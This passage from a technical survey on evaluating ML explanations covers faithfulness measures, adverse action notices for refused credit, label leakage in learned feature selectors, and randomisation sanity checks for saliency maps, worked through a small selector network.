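P lists the exact effect of switching off each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But it has the worst sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 alone give an output of only 1. R has the best comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which give that same output of 1. Removing only one of features 3 and 4 lowers the output by just 2 or 1.

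The three measures disagree because a feature's effect depends on which other features are on, and each measure uses different combinations. The values are exact, and every comparison uses an ordinary input of the model. Switching a feature on never lowers the output, so the example doesn't rely on a strange model.

### Is faithfulness one thing?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude from such cases that faithfulness is a single relation, accuracy about the model's behaviour, which the general definition leaves partly unspecified. An explanation must make a definite claim before it can be accurate, and a list of features alone doesn't make one. The list {3, 4} might mean that the output depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. In the example, the output falls by 19 when these features are removed and by 14 when only they are kept, so the list does much better on one reading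 than on the other. On this view, the right measure depends on which claim the explanation's user needs, so it is a mistake to look for a single correct measure.

This seems right about the reversals above, but it doesn't settle whether people share a single concept of faithfulness. The formula covers only measures that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would reject that restriction. With bits as inputs, for example, none of these measures could distinguish the selector's decision tree from its four-unit network. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to explanations that score or select input features, where the restriction is more reasonable.

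Others doubt the concept of faithfulness itself. Jacovi and Goldberg, in later work, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed completing it with the causal story that people read into an explanation. Their view is close to that of Shanklin and colleagues, since both make what an explanation claims depend on its audience. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found that faithfulness measures for graph neural networks are not interchangeable. Shanklin and colleagues quote them as doubting that faithfulness is always "a sensible design goal" for these networks. But a term can have several precise versions without being confused, and each version gives a definite answer in the four-feature example.

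A more practical objection is that some measures don't measure faithfulness well. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four measures on decision trees, whose reasoning can be read directly. They explained each prediction by listing the pixels on the tree's path to it, weighted by impurity, a measure of how mixed the outputs are at each question. They treated these explanations as perfectly faithful, so three of the measures should have given 1 and the fourth, infidelity, should have given 0. On pictures of simple shapes, the three averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22, and infidelity averaged 6. The first measure's average fell from 0.79 to 0.30 on pictures with textured backgrounds, where blacked-out pixels look less natural.

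The test is less decisive than it looks, because the tree determines the path but not the weights given to the questions along it. A common method weights each question by how much it reduces the mixture of outputs. In the selector's tree, the outputs stay evenly split until the final question about a data bit, so both address bits would get a weight of zero. That explanation would deserve a lower score, since flipping either address bit changes the output at the example input. The results do show how much the scores depend on the data, but they don't show that the measures scored perfect explanations too low.

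*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that some measures are flawed. It shows that a graph network that produces an explanation along with each prediction can predict as well as possible while its explanations have nothing to do with how it reaches its answers. An attacker could use this to hide reliance on a sensitive attribute, and most measures can fail to flag these explanations. Such a measure may correctly test some weaker claim, but that claim is of no use to an auditor looking for hidden discrimination.

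One way to compare measures is to count how often each ranks the better of two explanations higher, which *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) calls diagnosticity. This requires knowing which explanation is better. That is easy when the worse one is random, but a measure that ranks random explanations lower may still fail to distinguish between two serious candidates. For P, Q and R, nobody can say which is better without first choosing a claim. Diagnosticity can show that a measure is poorly suited to a purpose, but someone still has to choose the purpose.

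### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues work through one such decision using adverse action notices, the letters in which US creditors must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2025 the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on applying this requirement to complex algorithms, but the requirement remains in force.

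Researchers at Wells Fargo, a bank, proposed a procedure for writing these notices. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then calculates a Shapley value for each factor and reports the k factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, the procedure ranks notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure can therefore be written in the same form as the other measures, so we can ask whether the law supports each of its choices.

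The law gives some support for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because a notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it and should show applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation includes such a comparison among its examples, but it also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, so a reference near the cut-off is well justified but not compulsory. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

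The law doesn't specify how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

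Other measures would choose differently among the two-reason notices:

| Notice | Sum of Shapley values | Fall if both are corrected | Rise if only these two are adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, short history | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The third column corresponds to comprehensiveness, which ranks late payments and short history first, tied with late payments and high credit use. The last column corresponds to sufficiency, which agrees with the bank's procedure here.

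Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so the method assigns no effect to either factor. Shapley values would divide the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank factors. The rules also require no particular method, and creditors don't have to say how much each factor counted.

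### When the number of reasons is fixed

The bank's procedure fixes k before anyone looks at the applicant. Every notice therefore lists k factors, whether the model refused the application over one serious problem or six moderate ones, and faithfulness affects only which factors are listed. This makes notices easy to compare, because none can score better merely by listing more factors. But applicants can't learn anything about the decision from the length of the list.

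It can also conflict with the official interpretation, which forbids leaving out any principal reason. A fixed k satisfies that rule only if no applicant has more than k principal reasons, and it adds lesser factors to the notice of anyone who has fewer. In the example, inquiries takes second place with a value of 2.5, and two factors with values of 2 are left out. With k = 3, those two factors would tie for last place, and an arbitrary rule would have to drop one of them even though neither has any effect without the other.

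The length of a notice could instead vary with the applicant, as it does with the Sparse Explanation Value, but that would make the choice of reference more important. A reference close to the decision boundary fits a notice's purpose best, but it may require longer notices, as it did on the FICO credit data. Grouping features also makes it harder to count reasons, since "credit history" is one reason but may cover several features.

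### Reporting a faithfulness score

The advice from Sarpong and Commey to report the choices behind attribution scores applies equally to scores that measure faithfulness. A reader needs at least the following:

- what the explanation claims, for example that its features are enough to keep the output or that its scores predict the size of a change;
- how the comparison inputs were made, including the fill-in or noise, how many features changed at once, and whether a feature is a pixel, a word or a group;
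- which output the measure uses and which changes in it count in the explanation's favour;
- how the measure combines comparisons, and how much its scores vary between inputs;
- what random explanations of the same size score.

The choice of output can change which explanation ranks higher, even between probability and log-odds, which always rise and fall together. Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 50%. Removing the features named by one explanation lowers the log-odds by 4 in one comparison and 0 in another, while removing those named by a second explanation lowers the log-odds by 1.5 both times. The first explanation has the larger average fall in log-odds (2 against 1.5), but the second has the larger average fall in probability (32 percentage points against 24).

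Faithfulness scores for circuits need the same care. The post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments often vary and finds that the scores of published circuits are highly sensitive to such details. Even the term "mean ablation" doesn't fully describe an experiment, because the averages depend on the texts used to compute them.

For a small model, a full report can fit into two sentences. At the selector's example input, if a1 and d2 are held at their values and the other four bits are set by fair coin flips, the output stays at 1 with probability 0.75. If a randomly chosen pair of features is held instead, the average probability is 0.45.

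## Can the choice of features give away the answer?

When an explanation includes only a few features, the reader learns both their values and which features were chosen. That choice can reveal the model's output even when the values are not evidence for it.

Suppose a rule explains the six-input selector by highlighting d0 whenever the output is 0 and d1 whenever it is 1. At the example input, a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0), the output is 1, so the rule highlights d1, which is not selected there and has the value 0. If all 64 inputs are equally likely, the chance that the output is 1 given only that d1 is 0 is 3/8. But someone who knows the rule can tell that the output is 1 just from seeing d1 highlighted, without looking at its value. Information about the answer that comes from which features an explanation names, rather than from their values, is called *leakage*.

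Other leaking rules look more sensible. One uses the address bits to find the data bit they pick and then highlights only that bit, which is d2 at the example input. Knowing that d2 is 1 raises the chance of an output of 1 only to 5/8, but anyone who knows the rule can read the output from the highlighted bit every time.

### Networks that learn a code

Nobody would write the d0-or-d1 rule on purpose, but a network can learn one like it. Methods such as SHAP run the model many times for each input, so some researchers train a network to pick the features in a single pass. Two well-known methods, L2X and INVASE, train a pair of networks together. A *chooser* (usually called a selector) sees the whole input x and picks a set of features S. A predictor sees only the values of those features, x_S, with the rest blanked out, and has to predict the label y. Training looks for the pair that maximises

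$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S) - \lambda |S|\big]$$

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label and λ is the price of each feature. (L2X fixes the number of features instead of charging for them.)

This objective doesn't require the values of the selected features to matter. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The chooser computes the label itself and encodes it in the position of the selected feature. In their experiment on handwritten digits, L2X selected one pixel out of 784, and its predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

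A separate network, EVAL-X, was trained to expose such codes by predicting the label from random subsets of features. It isn't trained on the chooser's selections, so it can't learn the code. When given the single pixel L2X selected from each image, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits. With INVASE's selections, EVAL-X was 50.3% accurate, compared with 93.1% for INVASE's own predictor.

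They also prove that the best solution leaves out features that only determine which other features matter, like the selector's address bits. In their medical example, a heart scan may best predict a patient's risk of death if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be the best predictor if troponin is normal. An explanation that includes only the scan or the X-ray doesn't show why that image was relevant.

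### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define the problem formally. A chooser has no *label leakage* if learning that it chose S never changes the probability of the label, once the values in S are known:

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{chooser picked } S)$$

It has no *feature leakage* if the same holds for the values of the features it left out:

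$$p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S,\ \text{chooser picked } S)$$

The rule that names only the picked data bit fails both conditions. At the example input, learning that the rule chose d2 raises the probability that the output is 1 from 5/8 to 1, and the probability that the address is (1,0) from 1/4 to 1.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a chooser is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when its probability of picking any feature set S depends only on the values in S, so one counterexample is enough to show leakage. Flipping a1 at the example input makes the rule select d0 instead of d2, although d2 hasn't changed. A rule that always selects both address bits and the data bit they point to has no leakage, because the address bits fully determine the choice.

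The condition severely limits very short explanations. If every combination of feature values is possible, a chooser that names exactly one feature can avoid leakage only by picking it without regard to the input. On the selector, such a chooser can support the right output at most 5/8 of the time.

A guaranteed sufficient set can't have label leakage, since its values already determine the output, but it can still have feature leakage. Suppose a rule includes all four data bits when they are equal, and otherwise includes the address bits and the data bit they select. Choosing {a1, a2, d2} then reveals that the data bits are not all equal, but this adds no information about the output.

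### Explaining one class at a time

SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients don't train a chooser, but the user must pick which class's score to explain. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that this choice can also leak the label. If the user picks the true label, features that lower its probability get low scores and drop out of the explanation. They imagine a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital, whose notes include "denies chest pain". Leaving out "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. They prove that the top-ranked features selected using the true label can predict it better, on average, than the full input does.

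If the user picks the predicted class instead, this can't happen on average, because the prediction is calculated from the input, so it can't contain more information about the label than the input does. But for a particular input, the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. For example, a doctor who reads only the highlighted notes of a patient with a 52% predicted risk of death may miss the reasons for optimism.

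This idea of leakage is narrower than the one in Oosterhuis and colleagues' definitions. The selector's full input always determines its output, so no explanation can predict that output better than the full input does. Even the d0-or-d1 rule therefore doesn't leak in this sense.

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues (2023) propose SHAP-KL, which scores features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes together. On three medical datasets, they compared it and two similar methods with seven methods that explain only one class, in this case the predicted one. The methods that consider all classes did better on average for heart recordings and retinal photographs, but worse for hospital notes. On the heart recordings, the best method of each type scored almost the same (−0.068 and −0.069, where higher is better). So the theoretical case for considering every class is clear,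 but there is little evidence yet that it helps in practice when the user explains the predicted class.

### Scores that reward leaking explanations

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, ask which evaluations can detect label leakage, which they call encoding. ROAR, which removes features and retrains, can give a leaking explanation a perfect score. If the data bit the selector picks is removed from every input, nothing that remains predicts the output, so the explanation seems complete even though it omits the address.

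EVAL-X does better, since an explanation that achieves the best possible EVAL-X score can't leak. But when explanations have to be shorter than that, a leaking one can score higher than one that doesn't leak. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S;\, y \mid x_S)\big]$$

EVAL-X is now the average log-probability of the correct label given the named values. E_S records whether the chooser picked S, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much E_S reveals about the label once the values in S are known. They set α to 20. For the selector, all of these quantities can be calculated exactly:

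| What the explanation names | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both address bits and the data bit they pick | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d2 on every input | −0.66 | 0 | −0.66 |
| Only the data bit that the address picks | −0.47 | 0.14 | −3.3 |
| d0 if the output is 0, d1 if it is 1 | −0.66 | 0.66 | −13.9 |

With no features, the EVAL-X score would be −0.69, and any STRIPE-X score below this indicates leakage. On its own, EVAL-X scores the picked data bit higher than a constant d2, and it gives the constant d2 and the d0-or-d1 rule the same score.

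Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in images where a coloured patch determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. An explanation that selected the relevant picture but left out the patch scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, higher than the −0.61 for one that always selected the same picture. On STRIPE-X, the first explanation scored lower than the second, at −0.87 against −0.61. On ROAR, the first explanation scored the same as the complete one, which included the patch.

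EVAL-X is easier to fool when it is measured by accuracy. A well-trained EVAL-X that sees only a data bit of 1 gives an output of 1 a probability of 5/8, so it predicts 1. The picked data bit always equals the output, so EVAL-X's accuracy is 100% from a single feature.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did something similar with film reviews. They took a classifier's prediction and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, without running the classifier again. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy from ten words or word fragments and 92.4% from a hundred, compared with the classifier's own 92.5%. Many of these words are probably real evidence about the review, so the highlights aren't an arbitrary code. But they omit words that support the other label, and any classifier that made the same prediction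 would get the same highlights.

They also manipulated sufficiency and comprehensiveness by wrapping the classifier in a program that recognises reviews with words removed and changes the classifier's confidence only on those. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while accuracy on whole reviews stayed the same.

When language models explain their own answers, the words they select can give away the answer. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. A final sentence either left the adjectives as they were or said to swap them. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for every word that its choice of explanation relied on. In over 70% of cases, the model named the adjective that applied to the film but not the final sentence, which determined which adjective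 that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to limit the information given to the model that chooses the features. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, train an explainer to send a few words of a text to a simple second model, which tries to predict a classifier's output. To discourage trivial codes, they forbid common function words and gradually reduce how often the explainer receives the classifier's prediction, to 20% of the time. These measures make a code harder to learn, but the explainer still receives the text and could infer the prediction from it.

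REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues (2021) proposed along with EVAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets of the features so that it can't learn to infer the answer from which features the chooser selects. On the digits, EVAL-X reached 86.7% accuracy from the pixels REAL-X selected. On synthetic data where one feature determines which of two formulas applies, REAL-X selected that feature for every input, while L2X and INVASE selected it for 24–62% of inputs. However, the predictor has to handle an enormous number of possible subsets, and REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did.

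REAL-X can still leak when explanations must be very short. The chooser sees the whole input, so it can pick values that point to the right answer, as the selector did when it picked the data bit. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch of the animal images, it always picked a patch from the relevant picture and left out the colour. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and another method, TabNet, on a ten-bit problem, small enough to calculate how good predictions can be without leakage at each explanation length. All four methods beat this limit, so they must leak.

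*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the value that replaces unnamed features. If that value is always zero, the selector can name a switching feature only when it is below its threshold, and the predictor can treat a zero as meaning "above the threshold". The feature is then missing from about half of the explanations. In the paper's tests, INVASE named it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

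Their own method replaces unselected features with random draws from the data, and it typically selected the switching feature every time. Training and explaining took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. However, the method blends each feature's real value with a random one and selects the feature only if the real share is above half, so the predictor can still get information from features that the explanation leaves out. The guarantee against leakage applies only when each feature is either kept or replaced completely, and the replacements match the kept features.

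Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid leakage entirely by revealing features one step at a time. Their method, SUWR, chooses what to reveal next using only the features it has already revealed, and it can't hide them again. On the selector, it could read a1, then a2, then the data bit they select, as the decision tree does. SUWR has to make its first choice without seeing any of the input, and it runs the chooser again at each step, so it is slow on long inputs. For clothing photographs, it reveals patches of nine pixels instead of single pixels. The guarantee against leakage applies only to a predictor that receives only the revealed features, so SUWR can't provide it for an existing network that uses the whole input.

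STRIPE-X doesn't require a new chooser, but it does need trained models to estimate its probabilities. Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can make a good explanation appear to leak when α is large, or let a leaking one pass when α is small.

### Does leakage matter when explaining a model?

The goal of much of this work is to find features that predict a label in the data. As Puli and colleagues say, the same definitions apply to a model if its outputs replace the recorded labels. But the harm from leakage depends on what the explanation is meant to show.

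If the claim is that the named features are enough to produce the output, leakage matters as much when explaining a model as when explaining data. It is easier to check when explaining a model, because the original network was never trained with the chooser and could not have learned its code. With d1 held at 0 and random bits elsewhere, the selector outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the d0-or-d1 rule fails at the example input. With d2 held at 1, the probability is 5/8. Reporting 5/8 does not overstate what d2 shows, even though the choice of d2 leaks the address.

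If the claim is only that a certain change would alter the output, leakage can't make it false. Changing d2 flips the selector's output at the example input, regardless of how d2 was chosen.

A complete ban on leakage would also exclude some useful explanations. If a bank gives a missing credit history as its only reason for refusing a loan, the applicant can infer something about the features it didn't mention, such as that their income was probably acceptable. This is feature leakage, but it does the applicant no harm. Leaving out a feature is more serious when a medical researcher uses explanations to find out which measurements a model relies on. If the explanations include the heart scan for some patients and the chest X-ray for others, but never the troponin level that determines which of the two is included, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use troponin.

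## Does the explanation depend on what the model has learned?

The words that Hsia and colleagues highlighted in film reviews would have been the same for any classifier that made the same prediction. A cruder method could explain the selector by marking every input that isn't zero. At the example input, a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0), this gives a1 and d2, the same pair that integrated gradients pick out from the all-zero reference. The pair also gets a perfect sufficiency score when the other inputs are filled in with zeros. But the method never runs the network, so it would give the same answer for any other network.

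### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two *randomisation checks* to test whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The first replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the explanation for the same input. They randomised the layer nearest the output first, then added one layer at a time until no learned weights were left, and they also randomised single layers on their own. If the explanation stays the same throughout, it doesn't depend on the learned weights, and a developer can't use it to find a fault in them.

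The second check trains another network of the same design on the same inputs, but with the labels shuffled. Such a network can memorise its training data (the one tested reached over 95% accuracy on it) but does no better than chance on new data. If shuffling the diagnoses in the training data left the explanation of a CT scan unchanged, that explanation could not show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

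Marking the non-zero inputs fails both checks. Integrated gradients are harder to judge. Suppose scrambling the selector's weights leaves only one hidden unit active between the all-zero reference and the example input, and this unit has no bias and weights of 2 on a1 and −1 on d2. The scores become 2 for a1 and −1 for d2. All other scores must stay at 0 because those features have the same value in both inputs.

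| Method | Scores for a1 and d2 before | After | Rank correlation, signs ignored | Rank correlation, signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking non-zero inputs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | 2, −1 | 0.98 | 0 |

If we drop the signs of the attributions, integrated gradients look almost as bad as the method that ignores the model, but if we keep the signs, the two methods look completely different.

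### Edges without a model

Adebayo and colleagues ran the checks on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on small networks that recognise digits or clothing. They compared maps by rank correlation with and without the signs of the values, by structural similarity (which compares small patches of two images), and by the directions of the edges in each map.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels |
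|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether explanations change when a model's weights are randomized. It concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps) fail. But by structural similarity on Inception, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

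An edge detector, which uses no model and no training data, produced maps very similar to those from guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues attribute part of this similarity to the design of image networks. They consider a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. In an area of even colour they are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same score, but at an edge the pattern changes and so do the scores. This happens even if the filter's weights are random, so someone who sees the outline of a bird in the map may wrongly conclude that the network has recognised a bird.

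### How similar is too similar?

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in *A Note about* to how an earlier workshop version of this work had compared the maps. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black reference, these pixels score zero for every network, and the shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are set to zero in the same places.

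When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation between the trained and scrambled networks' maps fell to about 0.4, even when they ignored signs. Two sets of random gradients multiplied by the same image had an average correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. This is convincing evidence that integrated gradients depend on the weights. It doesn't show that users can tell a trained network's map from a scrambled one's, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that how people read such maps needs more work.

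The image enters the scores through the factor x − x′, which multiplies the average gradient. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested the effect of leaving this factor out. On Inception, structural similarity after scrambling was almost half as high without it. On a language model that classifies film reviews, the maps became dissimilar with or without the factor, probably because each word's score is a sum of many numbers that partly cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise comparing maps with and without the factor. In the selector, leaving it out gives ½ for a1, −½ for a2 and ½ for d2, so a2 reappears, but the scores no longer measure contributions to the difference between the two inputs.

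A low similarity can mislead too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the structural similarity of two patches, A and B, is a product of two factors. One compares the patches' average scores, and the other is

$$\frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here cov is the covariance between the patches, var is the variance of each one, and k is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes this factor tiny. A map of pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

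Newer studies show that similarity measures can disagree widely. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) scrambled a medical image classifier that produces its own explanation maps. The maps before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap is more informative here because cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values.

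A sensible alternative is to compare the explanations of scrambled networks with each other. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) did this for integrated gradients on a weather model, using five random sets of weights. The scrambled models' explanations always resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's. This is good evidence that training changed the explanations, and it doesn't require a threshold for "similar".

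### When the right explanation hardly changes

Randomizing the last layer may leave much of the computation intact. The selector's output layer adds up the four hidden units with weights of 1. If we replace these weights with random numbers, the output at the example input changes from 1 to some number c. But h2 is still the only active unit, and fixing a1, a2 and d2 still fixes the output. The gradient becomes c, −c and c for these three features and stays at 0 for the rest. A correct explanation must still include the same features, and if c is positive, their ranking doesn't change.

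Binder and colleagues show that something similar happens in large networks. Features that strongly activate the lower layers tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. For example, suppose there are equally many strong and weak signals, and every strong one is at least five times as large as any weak one. By their theorem, the chance that the weak signals contribute more than the strong ones to a positive total is at most about 6%. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar.

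Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than gradients and integrated gradients when they replaced the highest-scored patches of an image with blurred ones. LRP divides the output among the inputs of each unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. This result contradicts the ranking from the randomisation check, but either ranking could be wrong, since tests that remove patches can give smooth maps better scores. They recommend using the check only to establish whether scrambling has an effect, and not to rank the methods that pass.

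The order of scrambling matters for the same reason. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), after the weights in the last three layers of an image classifier were randomized, the maps from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. This shows that the method is insensitive to the learned weights in those layers, but it might still depend on the weights in earlier ones. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by scrambling layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. The correlations were low in all three cases.

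Also, on some tasks the right explanation is the same for a trained network and a random one. An image of a digit contains nothing else, so a random network may highlight the digit for that reason alone, and a trained network should highlight it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore created tasks where the two explanations should differ. In one, the network had to decide whether half of the digit was missing. On this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, so it passed the check that it had failed on ordinary digits. The paper shows example maps but no similarity scores, which is a weakness because such maps are easy to misjudge by eye. But one clear change is enough to refute the claim that a method always ignores the weights.

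Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that how sensitive an explanation is to the model's weights can depend more on the model than on the explanation method. They scored this sensitivity by visible changes in the saliency maps of three networks that locate objects in photographs.

| Network | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
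|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on that network, and guided backpropagation's high score there is also the gradient's score. The scores rest on visual judgements of 15 images, but they show why a method's result on one network shouldn't be assumed to hold for all networks.

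### Revised checks

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the check. The first averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and scrambles the layers from the bottom up. This removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient maps from before and after scrambling became much more similar, while the similarity barely changed for guided backpropagation.

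The second version compares the complexity of the explanation before and after scrambling the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the original explanation, ê is the one for the scrambled network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. The scrambled network should have a less orderly explanation, so the entropy should rise. In the selector example, the integrated gradients scores go from two distinct values (½ and 0) to three (2, 0 and −1), and the entropy rises by 36%. For the method that marks non-zero inputs, the entropy doesn't rise.

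This version no longer depends on a similarity measure, but a correct explanation does not always become more complex after scrambling. If scrambling switched off all the selector's hidden units around the example input, the gradient would be zero everywhere, which is the correct explanation. Its entropy would fall to zero, so the check would penalise it.

Hedström and colleagues also tested how consistently each version behaves under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one new version beat the original in all 16 comparisons, though many differences were small and the best score was only 0.74. The new versions also changed the ranking of methods. The entropy version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods that had beaten it in 2018. The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so all ten passed the simple yes-or-no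 test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines the calculation behind a map as well as the map itself. It treats gradients and LRP as collections of weighted paths from the output back towards the input, and measures how much these paths change. After scrambling, the paths differed from the originals about as much as the paths of two unrelated random networks do. Yet on a vision transformer, maps from the paper's own version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals when compared by the size of their values. Much of the change in the calculation was therefore not visible in the maps. The paper acknowledges that this is still a failure for a user who sees only the map.

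### Why passing isn't enough

A useless method can easily pass the test. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the model's weights and output the resulting numbers as attribution scores. Changing any weight would change all the scores, but they would be unrelated to which features matter. Hedström and colleagues included random scores in their comparison, and even the entropy version didn't always rank them last.

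Sarpong and Commey therefore call both randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) takes the same view of its results on Aurora, a weather model. Scrambling the weights made the maps from integrated gradients and two other methods almost uniform. This shows that the original maps depended on what Aurora had learned, but not that they identified the right parts of the atmosphere.

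Responding to scrambling is necessary only in the sense that a sound method must do so for some network and some input. It need not respond every time, as the selector's output layer shows. Marking the non-zero inputs never responds, so it fails this requirement.

### Tests with a known answer

A stricter test uses a case where the evaluator knows what the explanation should be. Yona and Greenfeld built two such cases. In the first, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In the second, they put two small photographs side by side, each from a different group of five classes, and trained a network to identify the class of the photograph from the first group. It reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both gradients and guided backpropagation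 highlighted the relevant object, such as the espresso in an image that also contained a baboon.

These results are encouraging for both methods, but unlike the tests of REAL-X on synthetic data, they don't show how often the explanations were right.

For the selector, we can count every case. Suppose the right explanation gives non-zero scores to both address bits and the data bit they pick, and to nothing else. (Software normally treats the slope of a ReLU exactly at zero as zero.)

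| Method | Right when the output is 1 | Right when the output is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | 8 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

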